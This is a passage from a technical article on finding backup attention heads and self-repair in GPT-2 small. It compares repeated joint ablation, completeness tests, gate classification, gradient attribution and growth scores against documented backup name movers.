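Suppose now that each backup restores everything that is missing. With p removed, b writes 1 and c writes 0. With p and b removed, c writes 1. The output stays at 1 in both cases and falls to 0 only when all three heads are removed. The loss from removing any one head is zero, as is every pairwise interaction, and the three-way term is 1.

The table compares the two readouts in both versions of the example.

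| Readout | Repair | b, with p removed | c, with p removed | c, with p and b removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Conditional effect | 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Direct contribution | Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional effect | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With perfect repair, a loop that selects heads by conditional effect would stop in its first round without finding either backup, while one that selects by direct contribution would find b, remove it and then find c. With 60% repair, conditional effects show that both backups matter, but not that b acts before c.

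Direct contribution is thus the better guide to the next tier, because it shows which heads are performing the task now. The conditional effect is largest for the last tier, where no further backup can compensate. Neither readout is enough by itself. A head may write a lot that others could easily replace, as b does here, and a head that acts only by feeding a backup has no direct contribution.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates the problem to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks strike together, preventing either throw alone would not save the bottle, and the shattering is overdetermined. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and considers this the easier case, because researchers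 can ablate the components they know about and then look for others. With overdetermination, ablating one component at a time does not show researchers where to search.

Under perfect repair, b preempts c just as p preempts b, so once p is ablated, ablating b or c alone changes nothing. A researcher who looks only at conditional effects would then face the harder kind of search.

Restricting the search to pairs wouldn't help. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of three random binary inputs equal 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs gives no information about the output, so some standard measures of pairwise interaction are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as misleading values of plus or minus 1/4.

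It is unclear how often language models come this close to perfect redundancy. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. But in the chain of eight backups, 60% repair is enough to reduce those effects to 0.001, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

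Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do something similar by running GPT-2 small on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserting one head's output from the original sentence. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads on this test, but between 15th and 128th when ablated one at a time. The test works for these backups because they already write the correct name in the intact model. Inserting the intact output of b or c would add nothing, since that output is zero.

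### Two meanings of "tier"

A head's tier, as defined so far, is the round that first exposes it, so the tier depends on how the search selects heads. In the 60% example, b and c tie on conditional effect in the first round. Selecting every head above 0.2 puts both in the first tier. If heads are selected one at a time and the tie is broken in favor of c, b appears in the second round with an effect of 0.60. Selecting by direct contribution with a threshold of 0.5 reverses the order, with b in the first round and c in the second.

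A head's removal depth could be defined, independently of the search, as the smallest number of other heads that must be removed before this one matters. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the same kind of count to define something's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

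Only the counting applies to backup heads. In Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model, Billy's throw has no responsibility for breaking the bottle because his rock never hits it. By that standard, a dormant backup head would also have zero responsibility.

Removal depth still depends on the readout and the threshold. Under perfect repair, p, b and c all have a removal depth of 2 by ablation effect, because each matters only when the other two are gone. This correctly shows that the model can lose any two of the three, but it doesn't distinguish the primary from its backups. Measured by direct contribution, the depths are 0, 1 and 2, matching the order in which the heads take over. With 60% repair and a threshold of 0.5 for the ablation effect, all three heads have a depth of 2, while a threshold of 0.1 gives 0 for p and 1 for each backup.

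If a head becomes important once the loop has removed S, its removal depth is at most the number of heads in S. A head exposed in GPT-2 small after the three name movers and eight backups were removed could have a depth of 11, or of 1 if removing a single one of those heads would have exposed it. Restoring heads one at a time, and leaving each one restored only if the new head stays important, reduces S to a set with no unnecessary members. Even that set may not be the smallest, because removing a different combination of fewer heads might also expose the new head.

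Biologists face the same difficulty with genes whose role shows only after several knockouts. In *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis*, Imielinski and Belta (2008) searched a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism for minimal sets of reactions whose joint removal stops growth. They found more than 11,000, and a large majority contained five or more reactions. In a set of five, each reaction becomes indispensable only after the other four are removed. The result shows how deep redundancy can go in a network with many routes to the same product, though nothing comparable is known for attention heads.

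Finding the true minimum requires testing every combination, which is practical only for a small number of heads. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, covering all 1,024 subsets. For each head, they recorded its effect when removed alone and its smallest and largest effects across all combinations of the other nine. These measures don't depend on the order of removal. Name mover 10.0 had an effect of −0.24 when removed alone, and its largest effect was 0.78. However, the ten heads included no backup name movers, so the known backups could still compensate in every combination.

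## Searching over sets of heads

The number of possible sets of heads rises steeply with the size of the set. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads. Wang and colleagues' list of eight backups is one of about 3.2 trillion sets of that size that can be chosen from the 141 heads left after the three name movers are removed.

Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, testing every set of three heads would take less than three hours, but testing every set of eight would take about 2,000 years. In their timings, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, took about 0.18 seconds per ablation, so testing every set of three would take about a year.

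### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether their 26-head circuit was complete. They explain completeness with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, either of which can do the task. If a researcher found only the first, it would match the model perfectly. Removing the first circuit from both the researcher's circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the researcher's circuit is then empty while the model can still do the task with the second.

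Their criterion therefore covers every subset K of the circuit C. With M for the whole model and F for the average margin, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K.

The same comparison can reveal a missing tier. In the earlier example, b and then c each restore 60% of what is missing. If a researcher's circuit contains only p and b, removing p leaves the circuit with 0.60 and the model with 0.84, a gap of 0.24. Removing both p and b leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 0.60, a gap of 0.60. The gap is largest when K contains all the known heads, which is the set that repeated joint ablation would have removed by that point.

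A circuit can also fail this test when nothing is missing from it. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that K may be empty, in which case the score only measures how well the circuit matches the intact model. An irrelevant head that hurts the circuit's performance makes the circuit "incomplete", and removing that head makes it "complete" again. They also consider requiring a circuit to include every backup a debatable design decision.

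A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues considered this too many to check, though at Gong and colleagues' speed it would take about a month on one GPU. They sampled subsets in three ways:

- ten random subsets, with every subset equally likely
- each class of heads, such as all the name movers
- sets that a greedy search built up one head at a time

Only the greedy search found large gaps, of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's margin.

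The small gaps for random subsets and whole classes are weak evidence against further backups. A random subset has a 1 in 2,048 chance of containing all eleven name movers and backup name movers. The class knockouts removed the name movers in one test and the backups in another, but never both together. A second tier of backups could have gone unnoticed in all these tests.

### How the greedy search worked

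The appendix gives the procedure as follows.

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those in the circuit but not yet in K.
3. For each of the ten, calculate how much the circuit's margin changes when that head is removed along with K.
4. Add the head with the largest change to K, and go back to step 2.

Wang and colleagues ran this procedure ten times and kept the five sets with the largest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run. The random draw makes the runs differ, so a bad early choice in one doesn't ruin the whole search.

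Step 3 does not match the paper's description of the search. The main text says that it maximises the incompleteness score, which compares the circuit with the model. The printed formula is

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|,

which involves only the circuit. A search that followed it would favour heads whose removal changes the circuit a lot, even if the model changed just as much. The slip may be only in the printed formula. In either case 3.09 is the largest gap they found, and a more direct search might find a larger one.

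The paper lists four of the sets.

| Heads in K | Roles |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | Two name movers, two induction heads, one previous token head |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | One name mover, both negative name movers, one S-inhibition head, one induction head, one previous token head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | One negative name mover, one induction head, both previous token heads |
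| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | One name mover, both negative name movers, one backup, one duplicate token head, one induction head, one previous token head |

Wang and colleagues found these mixtures hard to interpret. All four sets contain at least one induction head and one previous token head, and only one contains a backup name mover. Perhaps the circuit's biggest omissions concern how the model detects the repeated name, rather than how it copies the other name. But if the search did use the printed formula, the induction and previous token heads might be there only because the circuit depends on them heavily.

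The greedy search found similarly large gaps in the simpler circuit, so adding the backup and negative name movers did not reduce the largest gaps it found.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) test completeness by removing the entire circuit from the model and measuring how far performance falls, which takes one measurement instead of millions. If the model still does the task, the circuit has left something out. A large fall is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because removing a single indispensable part can cause it. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the margin by knocking out the first MLP alone, so a "circuit" containing only that MLP would pass the test.

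### The cost of a round

A round of repeated joint ablation takes far less compute. Gong and colleagues' scan needs two ablations per candidate, one in the intact model and one with the primary heads removed, plus one run with only the primary heads removed. The table compares this with other searches in GPT-2 small and omits the single run of the intact model.

| Search | Calculation | Evaluations |
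|---|---|---|
| First round, 3 primary heads and 141 candidates | 2 × 141 + 1 | 283 |
| Pairwise interactions between candidates and primary heads | 141 + 3 + 141 × 3 | 567 |
| Second round, after adding 8 heads | 133 + 1 | 134 |
| Every pair of candidates, with the primary heads removed | 141 × 140 / 2 | 9,870 |
| Every subset of the candidates | 2¹⁴¹ | about 3 × 10⁴² |

The second round reuses the measurements from the intact model. Comparing a head's effect with its effect in the previous round also requires no extra model runs, since the researcher already has both numbers.

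Choosing eight heads by adding one per round takes about 1,240 evaluations, compared with 283 for taking the top eight from a single scan. (From the second round on, the run with only the removed set ablated doesn't need to be repeated, because the previous round already measured it.) The 1,240 evaluations take only about 25 seconds, and continuing until no heads were left would take about three and a half minutes. In a model this small, computing time is no reason to add heads in batches and risk merging two tiers.

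Shortcuts are more useful in larger models. Gong and colleagues' full scan of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes, and each further round would take about three. Gradient methods can estimate every head's effect from one forward and one backward pass, however many heads there are. They extrapolate from the effect of a small change to the effect of complete removal, which can be inaccurate when a backup head's response is not proportional to the change.

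### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Another way to save work is to look for signs of redundancy without testing combinations. Chen and colleagues treat a circuit as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another, and distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them, so each contributes its own share.

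They illustrate the gates with a toy transformer in which two heads feed a function of their combined output x. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second head outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Function | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

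If both heads are present and we remove one, the AND and ADDER outputs fall, but the OR output stays at 1. If both are absent and we restore one, the OR and ADDER outputs rise, but the AND output stays at 0. Removal therefore misses OR gates, and restoration misses AND gates. An edge that affects the output only under removal belongs to an AND gate, one that affects it only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that affects it under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

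Removal, or noising, means running a language model on the original sentence while replacing one input with its value from an altered sentence. Restoration, or denoising, means running the model on the altered sentence while putting back one input's original value. Most automated methods for finding circuits use only noising.

Chen and colleagues added denoising to three such methods. ACDC tests edges one at a time, EAP estimates their effects from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which edges to keep. The researchers applied each method to GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and two others, comparing circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Circuits found with both noising and denoising performed about as well on their own as those found with noising alone. But removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests that they captured more of the redundant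 routes.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the Mary-and-John task with 1,000 edges, two combined circuits disagreed on fewer edges than two noising-only circuits did, by an average of about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning. Some variation between noising-only circuits is expected, because a noising-only search can keep either side of an OR gate.

The OR gates that ACDC recovered on this task look like redundancy, because they nearly always joined inputs from the same class of head, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding a backup name mover. The AND gates usually joined inputs from different classes, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head.

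But the three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER gate. This seems to conflict with the knockout, in which removing all three reduced the margin by only 5%, probably because cutting an edge does less than ablating a head. If we cut the edge from head 9.9 to the output, head 10.6 still reads what 9.9 wrote, so it doesn't increase its own contribution. Gates between edges describe redundancy among the inputs to one component, and they can miss a backup that responds only when an earlier head is ablated. Denoising doesn't solve this, because a dormant backup's original output is close to zero and restoring it changes little.

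The labels also depend on how many edges the researcher keeps in each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges. Even so, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges. Partial repair also falls between OR and ADDER. In the 60% example, removing p causes a loss of 0.16, whereas the loss would be 0 for a perfect OR gate and 1 for an ADDER gate.

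### Where greedy choices fail

Two backups that can replace each other form an OR gate, which greedy searches handle badly. Suppose the primary head is gone and b and c can each produce the behaviour alone. If ACDC tests b first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC discards b permanently. Removing c then destroys the behaviour, so ACDC keeps c. In the opposite order, it would keep b. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, ACDC and EdgePruning each found one of the two heads in the OR gate. EAP found neither, because it estimates each head's effect with the other in place.

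As in the perfect-repair example, repeated joint ablation would find neither head by measuring conditional effects. ACDC finds one of them because it keeps b removed while testing c. When the loop seems to have finished, it could similarly remove the remaining heads one after another, without restoring any, until the margin falls. The head that causes the fall is a candidate backup, and one or more of the heads removed before it may have been compensating for its removal in earlier tests.

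Another remedy is to test heads in pairs. With the name movers removed, testing all 9,870 pairs of remaining heads in GPT-2 small would take a little over three minutes. The equivalent check in Llama-3.1-8B would take about a day. Pair testing would still miss three backups that can each compensate for the loss of the other two, since removing any two leaves the third in place.

Greedy searches can also keep heads that aren't needed. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one component gives the right answer and two others add constants of −1 and +1. Removing only one of the constants makes the output wrong, so a search that tests components one at a time would keep both, even though removing both leaves the output correct.

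Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit like this locally minimal, meaning that no single component can be removed even though a larger group could be. They prove that one greedy pass is enough to rule out such a group if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

The Mary-and-John circuit breaks this condition, because the 26-head circuit matched the model's margin less closely than the simpler circuit inside it. If the threshold for faithfulness lies between the two circuits' gaps from the model's margin, adding heads turns a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this measure of faithfulness. Removing heads raises the same problem, since taking out name mover 9.6 after the other two increased the isolated circuit's margin.

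### How hard the general problem is

Finding the smallest set directly may be hard even for a cleverer algorithm. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that several versions of this problem are hard for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks made of layers of neurons. The results below concern behaviour on a single given input.

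| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete |
| Check that the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a set H | coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Solvable in polynomial time |

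No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues show that the optimisation versions of the first two problems are also intractable under the standard kinds of approximation, so settling for a near-minimal set doesn't help. Limiting the network's depth doesn't help either. Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is even harder.

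These are worst-case results about neurons, so they don't prove that any particular search over attention heads is infeasible. A trained model might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it.

Their third problem is close to the question of how many head removals a model can compensate for. The running time grows exponentially with the size of H, but H can contain far fewer heads than the model. The eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small have only 2,048 subsets, which would take about 40 seconds to test. Twenty heads would take about six hours. A sensible approach is to use the loop to pick a short list of heads, then test every combination of them. This would give exact removal depths within the list, but it couldn't reveal a backup that the loop had missed.

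The fourth problem is easy because it asks for only one breaking point. If the components are removed in a fixed order, the behaviour is intact at the start and gone by the end, so at least one removal must break it. Testing the halfway point identifies a half that contains such a removal, and repeated halving finds it. For 141 heads this takes about eight measurements, so it could speed up the one-after-another removal described above. The head it finds depends on the order, and many of the heads removed before it may be irrelevant.

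Hadad and colleagues also use blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks a circuit. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. No faithful circuit can then be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. In small image-recognition models, they tested blocking sets of up to three components, and some of the circuits they found matched this lower limit. Three components would probably be too few for the Mary-and-John task, because about half of GPT-2 small's margin survived when Gong and colleagues removed all eleven name movers and backups.

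### Learning interactions from random ablations

A researcher can ablate many random sets of heads and fit a formula to the results, instead of following one path. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this by fitting a low-compute proxy to a language model's behaviour and extracting a limited number of interactions from the proxy. The paper includes a case study on the model's components.

It expresses interactions as Fourier coefficients. Suppose that each head has an even chance of being removed. The coefficient F(T) for a set of heads T is the average loss after multiplying each result by +1 if an even number of the heads in T were out and by −1 if the number was odd. Two conversions connect these coefficients to more familiar quantities:

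average effect of removing head i = −2 F({i})

interaction among the heads in T = (−2)^|T| × the sum of F over all sets that contain T

Here |T| is the number of heads in T, and the interactions are the same ones defined in the previous section.

In the perfect-repair example, the loss is 1 when p, b and c are all ablated, which happens in one random set out of eight, and 0 otherwise. F is therefore −1/8 for each single head, +1/8 for each pair and −1/8 for all three. As in the earlier calculation, the interaction between p and b is 4 × (1/8 − 1/8) = 0, and the three-way interaction is −8 × (−1/8) = 1.

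Removing p has an average effect of 1/4, because b and c are both ablated a quarter of the time. Removing b or c has the same average effect. Random ablation thus detects all three heads, although removing any one of them from the intact model changes nothing. It would also detect the two mutual backups that stop the loop.

The signal shrinks quickly as redundancy increases. If any one of n heads is enough, each head's average effect is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.001 for eleven heads. The Fourier form may also be a poor fit, because a single interaction among eleven heads becomes 2,048 equally small coefficients, and a method designed to find a few large ones could easily miss them.

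Removing heads more often would strengthen the signal. If each head had a 90% chance of being removed, all eleven would be removed in about 31% of the samples. But across all of GPT-2 small, that would mean removing about 130 of the 144 heads each time, and the model would probably no longer do anything recognisable. Limiting the random removals to a few dozen candidates from the loop would keep most of the model intact.

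## Tests against known backup heads

Each round of the loop uses a score to choose which heads to add, and a bad choice carries over into all later rounds. The Mary-and-John task is the most direct test of such a score because it is the only behaviour with a published list of individual backup heads. Gong and colleagues tested their growth score against that list.

The researchers zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and scored the remaining 141 heads. A good score should rank Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads near the top. Each test used 96 sentences, and the researchers ran it four times with different random selections of names, places and objects.

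They summarise each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets about 0.5. Eight backups and 133 other heads make 1,064 pairs, so a ROC-AUC of 0.94 means about 63 pairs are in the wrong order.

### How well each score finds the eight

The growth score, the rise in a head's ablation effect once the name movers are removed, reached 0.941. The table compares it with four alternatives. One of them, GradDrop (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), estimates effects from gradients. It did best of the three gradient methods that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model.

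| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC, all 141 heads | ROC-AUC, layers 9–11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in direct contribution | Intact and ablated | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Intact and ablated | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Ablation effect after removal | Ablated | 0.758 | – |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 | 0.691 |

All eight documented backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a score could do well merely by favouring late layers. The last column therefore covers only the 33 candidates in those layers, where growth still reaches 0.909.

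Subtracting the intact effect accounts for the rise from 0.758 to 0.941, because it lowers the scores of heads that have large effects both before and after the knockout.

When the heads of interest are rare, a score with a high ROC-AUC can still rank many false positives near the top. Four of the top eight heads by growth are documented backups, as are five of the top 15 and six of the top 20. Eight heads picked at random would include 0.45 documented backups on average, so growth does far better than chance, but a loop that added its top eight would also add four heads that aren't documented backups.

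Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them ranks nearly six of the eight documented backups in the top eight and all eight in the top 20. This is a better short list than subtraction gives here, but the difference between the two rankings is not statistically significant. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as the default for the reasons given earlier.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the test. Using only 16 sentences gives 0.931, two other sentence templates give 0.93 and 0.92, and replacing outputs with means instead of zeros gives 0.974. The small number of positives is a bigger source of uncertainty, with a 95% interval for growth of 0.885 to 0.986.

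The first version of the paper reported 0.91 for growth, 0.82 for GradDrop and 0.33 for single ablation. Growth had the highest score in both versions, but the other two scores changed so much that their exact values deserve little weight.

### Gradient methods that allow for self-repair

Attribution patching (AtP) is one of the gradient shortcuts mentioned earlier. It multiplies the change an ablation would make to a head's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the result responds to small changes in that output.

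Kramár and colleagues found that AtP can badly underestimate a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in the indirect part can cancel the small effect that remains. Self-repair produces this kind of cancellation. GradDrop addresses the problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

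The invented heads A and B from the first section show what this can and can't do. Head A writes 2.0 towards the answer, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.7 because B makes up the other 1.3. Suppose A and B are in different layers of a 12-layer model and the gradient estimates are exact.

- AtP scores A at 0.7.
- GradDrop gets 0 for A when it blocks A's own layer, 2.0 when it blocks B's layer and 0.7 for each of the other ten. It divides the total by 11 rather than 12, to allow for the pass that blocked A itself, which gives 0.82.
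- If B had made up 1.99 instead of 1.3, AtP would score A at 0.01 and GradDrop would score it at 0.19.
- Both methods score B at 0.3, its small contribution in the intact model.

GradDrop can therefore help find a primary head whose effect is hidden by self-repair, but it doesn't help find a dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' test it scored 0.665, barely above plain AtP's 0.650. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kramár and colleagues built GradDrop to estimate the effect of patching one component in an otherwise intact model. They also found that its benefit shrinks when the results are averaged over many prompts.

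Removing the name movers helps gradient methods much more. AtP rises to 0.767 in the ablated model, and to 0.911 after subtracting its score in the intact model. GradDrop rises to 0.779, and to 0.938 after the same subtraction, which nearly matches growth. So comparing the intact and ablated models seems to matter far more than the choice between gradients and real ablations.

This could greatly reduce the compute needed to run the loop in large models. However, we can only calculate these gradient scores if we know which answers to compare, which isn't necessary for measuring growth.

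Gong and colleagues argue that needing a specified answer is a weakness. They built an artificial test with 100 backups and 100 inert units, and varied the share of each backup's effect that fell on the answer rather than on other outputs. As that share dropped from 90% to 10%, a gradient score taken after removal fell from 0.95 to 0.59, while growth stayed at 0.90.

In GPT-2 small, that share is below 1% for all eight documented backups, so gradients should work very poorly. AtP still reached 0.767 after removal and 0.911 with the subtraction, which suggests that the artificial test probably exaggerates the problem.

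*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) deals with compensation inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. If one position's attention score is ablated, the softmax (which makes the weights add up to one) moves its weight to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores are ablated. The gradient for each score is close to zero, so both would appear irrelevant under AtP.

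In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax as if attention were spread more evenly, holds LayerNorm's scale fixed, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. On a benchmark for locating circuits, it had the highest average score on one of two measures and roughly tied with an established method on the other.

None of the three changes targets a dormant backup in another head. In the first version of their paper, Gong and colleagues ran a GIM-style score with the name movers removed and got only 0.63. Edin and colleagues also warn that an estimate of the joint effect is right only if the ablation would change several attention scores together, which GIM assumes is always the case.

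### What happens when the removed set is wrong

Any large disruption might make late heads look more important, whether or not they are backups for the heads that were removed. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing other sets of heads and checking whether the same eight backups appeared.

| Heads removed | Fall in margin | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Random heads that do similar damage | 0.30 | 0.43 |
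| Other heads from the same layers | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.36 |

Removing the induction heads does almost five times as much damage as removing the name movers but leaves the backups below chance. The S-inhibition heads do better than the other substitutes, perhaps because the name movers stop working properly without them.

For a stricter control, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in damage to the margin, effect on the whole output and average layer. On two fresh sets of sentences, these 16 controls averaged about 0.40, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 for the name movers. The ranking evidently depends on which heads are missing, since disruption of similar size elsewhere doesn't reproduce it.

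This result is encouraging for a single round of ablation but raises concerns about repeated rounds. When Gong and colleagues ablated unrelated heads along with the three name movers, recovery fell steadily.

| Unrelated heads added | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.74 |

The drop is expected, because a head's conditional effect includes its interactions with everything in the removed set. If that set contains an irrelevant head, the effects of heads that compensate for it or otherwise interact with it will also grow, and the score doesn't distinguish these heads from backups for the name movers. If the loop adds one of them to the set, it will run the next round with two wrong heads removed, and the basic procedure never restores a head.

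Four of the top eight heads by growth are undocumented, so adding all eight to the removed set for the second round could include as many as four unrelated heads. The drop to 0.74 is only a rough guide to the harm this would do, because the removed set had three correct heads in that test and would have seven in the second round.

Leaving out a correct head does much less damage in the first round. Growth scores 0.94 with one name mover left out, 0.97 with two and 0.94 with all three. This suggests adding only the strongest candidates, but in later rounds any backup left in place can hide the next tier.

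Holding LayerNorm's scale at its intact value also helps, raising the ROC-AUC to 0.983. The documented backups keep about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads falls from about zero to below zero. So rescaling mostly adds noise and isn't what makes the backups stand out. A loop could remove that noise in every round with little extra computation.

### Whether the chosen heads do the repairing

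Gong and colleagues ran three further checks on the top eight heads from each score, because agreement with a list doesn't prove that the chosen heads keep the margin up.

**Freezing.** The name movers were removed and the eight heads were held at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the removal. The further fall in the margin measures how much the eight heads' response had repaired.

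The circuit without backups differed from the full model by 0.47 in its response to the knockout. The completion test measured how much of this gap, labeled "incompleteness" in the table, remained after the eight heads were added to the circuit.

In the knockout test, they removed the eight heads along with the name movers and measured the margin on each sentence. They compared this with the margin on the same sentence after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the two margins.

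| Source of the eight heads | Documented backups among them | Freezing loss | Incompleteness | Knockout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Growth | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Growth as a ratio | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

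Growth's eight heads account for more of the repair than the eight documented heads do, and they close half of the gap in completeness. At least some of the undocumented heads among them must therefore be compensating too. The documented list is at a disadvantage in the freezing test because two of its heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the knockout.

A larger freezing loss does not necessarily mean a better set of backups. Freezing GradDrop's heads causes a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. The negative name movers would account for this, because freezing them keeps their opposition to the answer at full strength. The loss reflects real repair, but not by heads that take over copying the name.

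Knockouts have a similar problem. When the name movers and the documented backups are removed, GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in 71% of sentences. Removing growth's eight heads instead of the documented backups gives 78%, and removing GradDrop's eight gives 18%. Judged by damage alone, GradDrop would rank far ahead, although its result is the furthest from the documented one. It picks heads that the task needs even when the name movers are intact, so removing them hurts performance without showing which heads compensate for the name movers.

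Completion can mislead as well. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal brings incompleteness down to 0.18, the best figure in the table. But freezing them worsens the result by only 0.03, so they hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. Adding them seems to have brought the circuit's overall response closer to the model's for some other reason.

Gong and colleagues describe growth's knockout as a close match to the documented one. That seems generous, because the average distance of 0.99 is large against an intact margin of only 2.57, and the figure for random heads is 1.24. Growth looks better on the model's predictions as a whole, though. Its KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the documented knockout is 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

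### Labels that came from a knockout

These tests are partly circular. Wang and colleagues derived their labels from the same knockout that growth relies on, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method.

The change in direct contribution is closer still to the original procedure, which probably explains why it recovers the labels best, at 0.971. Its top eight heads do worse on the other checks, with a freezing loss of 1.62 and a knockout distance of 1.33, and they repeatedly include the negative name mover 10.7.

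To get labels that did not depend on ablation, Gong and colleagues used the five dormant name movers described earlier: three documented backups plus heads 11.1 and 11.6. Their selection method also correctly identified the three known name movers as the strongest contributors, and it excluded any head whose contribution was too close to theirs.

Growth identifies these five heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, while single ablation gets 0.444, slightly worse than chance. When the researchers varied the rules in 20 ways, the ROC-AUC for growth stayed between 0.970 and 0.992. They also compared the five with other heads from the same layers that had similar effects in the intact model. Freezing the five after the knockout caused a drop of 0.51, while freezing the comparison heads caused a drop of 0.13.

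This answers much of the objection and suggests that the original list was too short. With five heads to find among 141, a ROC-AUC of 0.983 means that only about 12 pairs are in the wrong order, so neither 11.1 nor 11.6 can rank much below 17th on growth. Some of the apparent errors in the top eight by growth may be backups that Wang and colleagues' threshold excluded.

Five heads is a very small set, though, and it was built to include only heads that look like name movers. It can't be used to test whether growth finds backups that work differently, such as head 11.2, which mainly writes "John" in the intact model.

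### Co-activation followed by ablation

If weights and attention patterns can reveal backups in the intact model, perhaps the loop could skip some of its removals. Co-activation is another signal that takes little compute to measure. Gong and colleagues measured how closely the size of each head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and this measure alone identifies the documented backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93.

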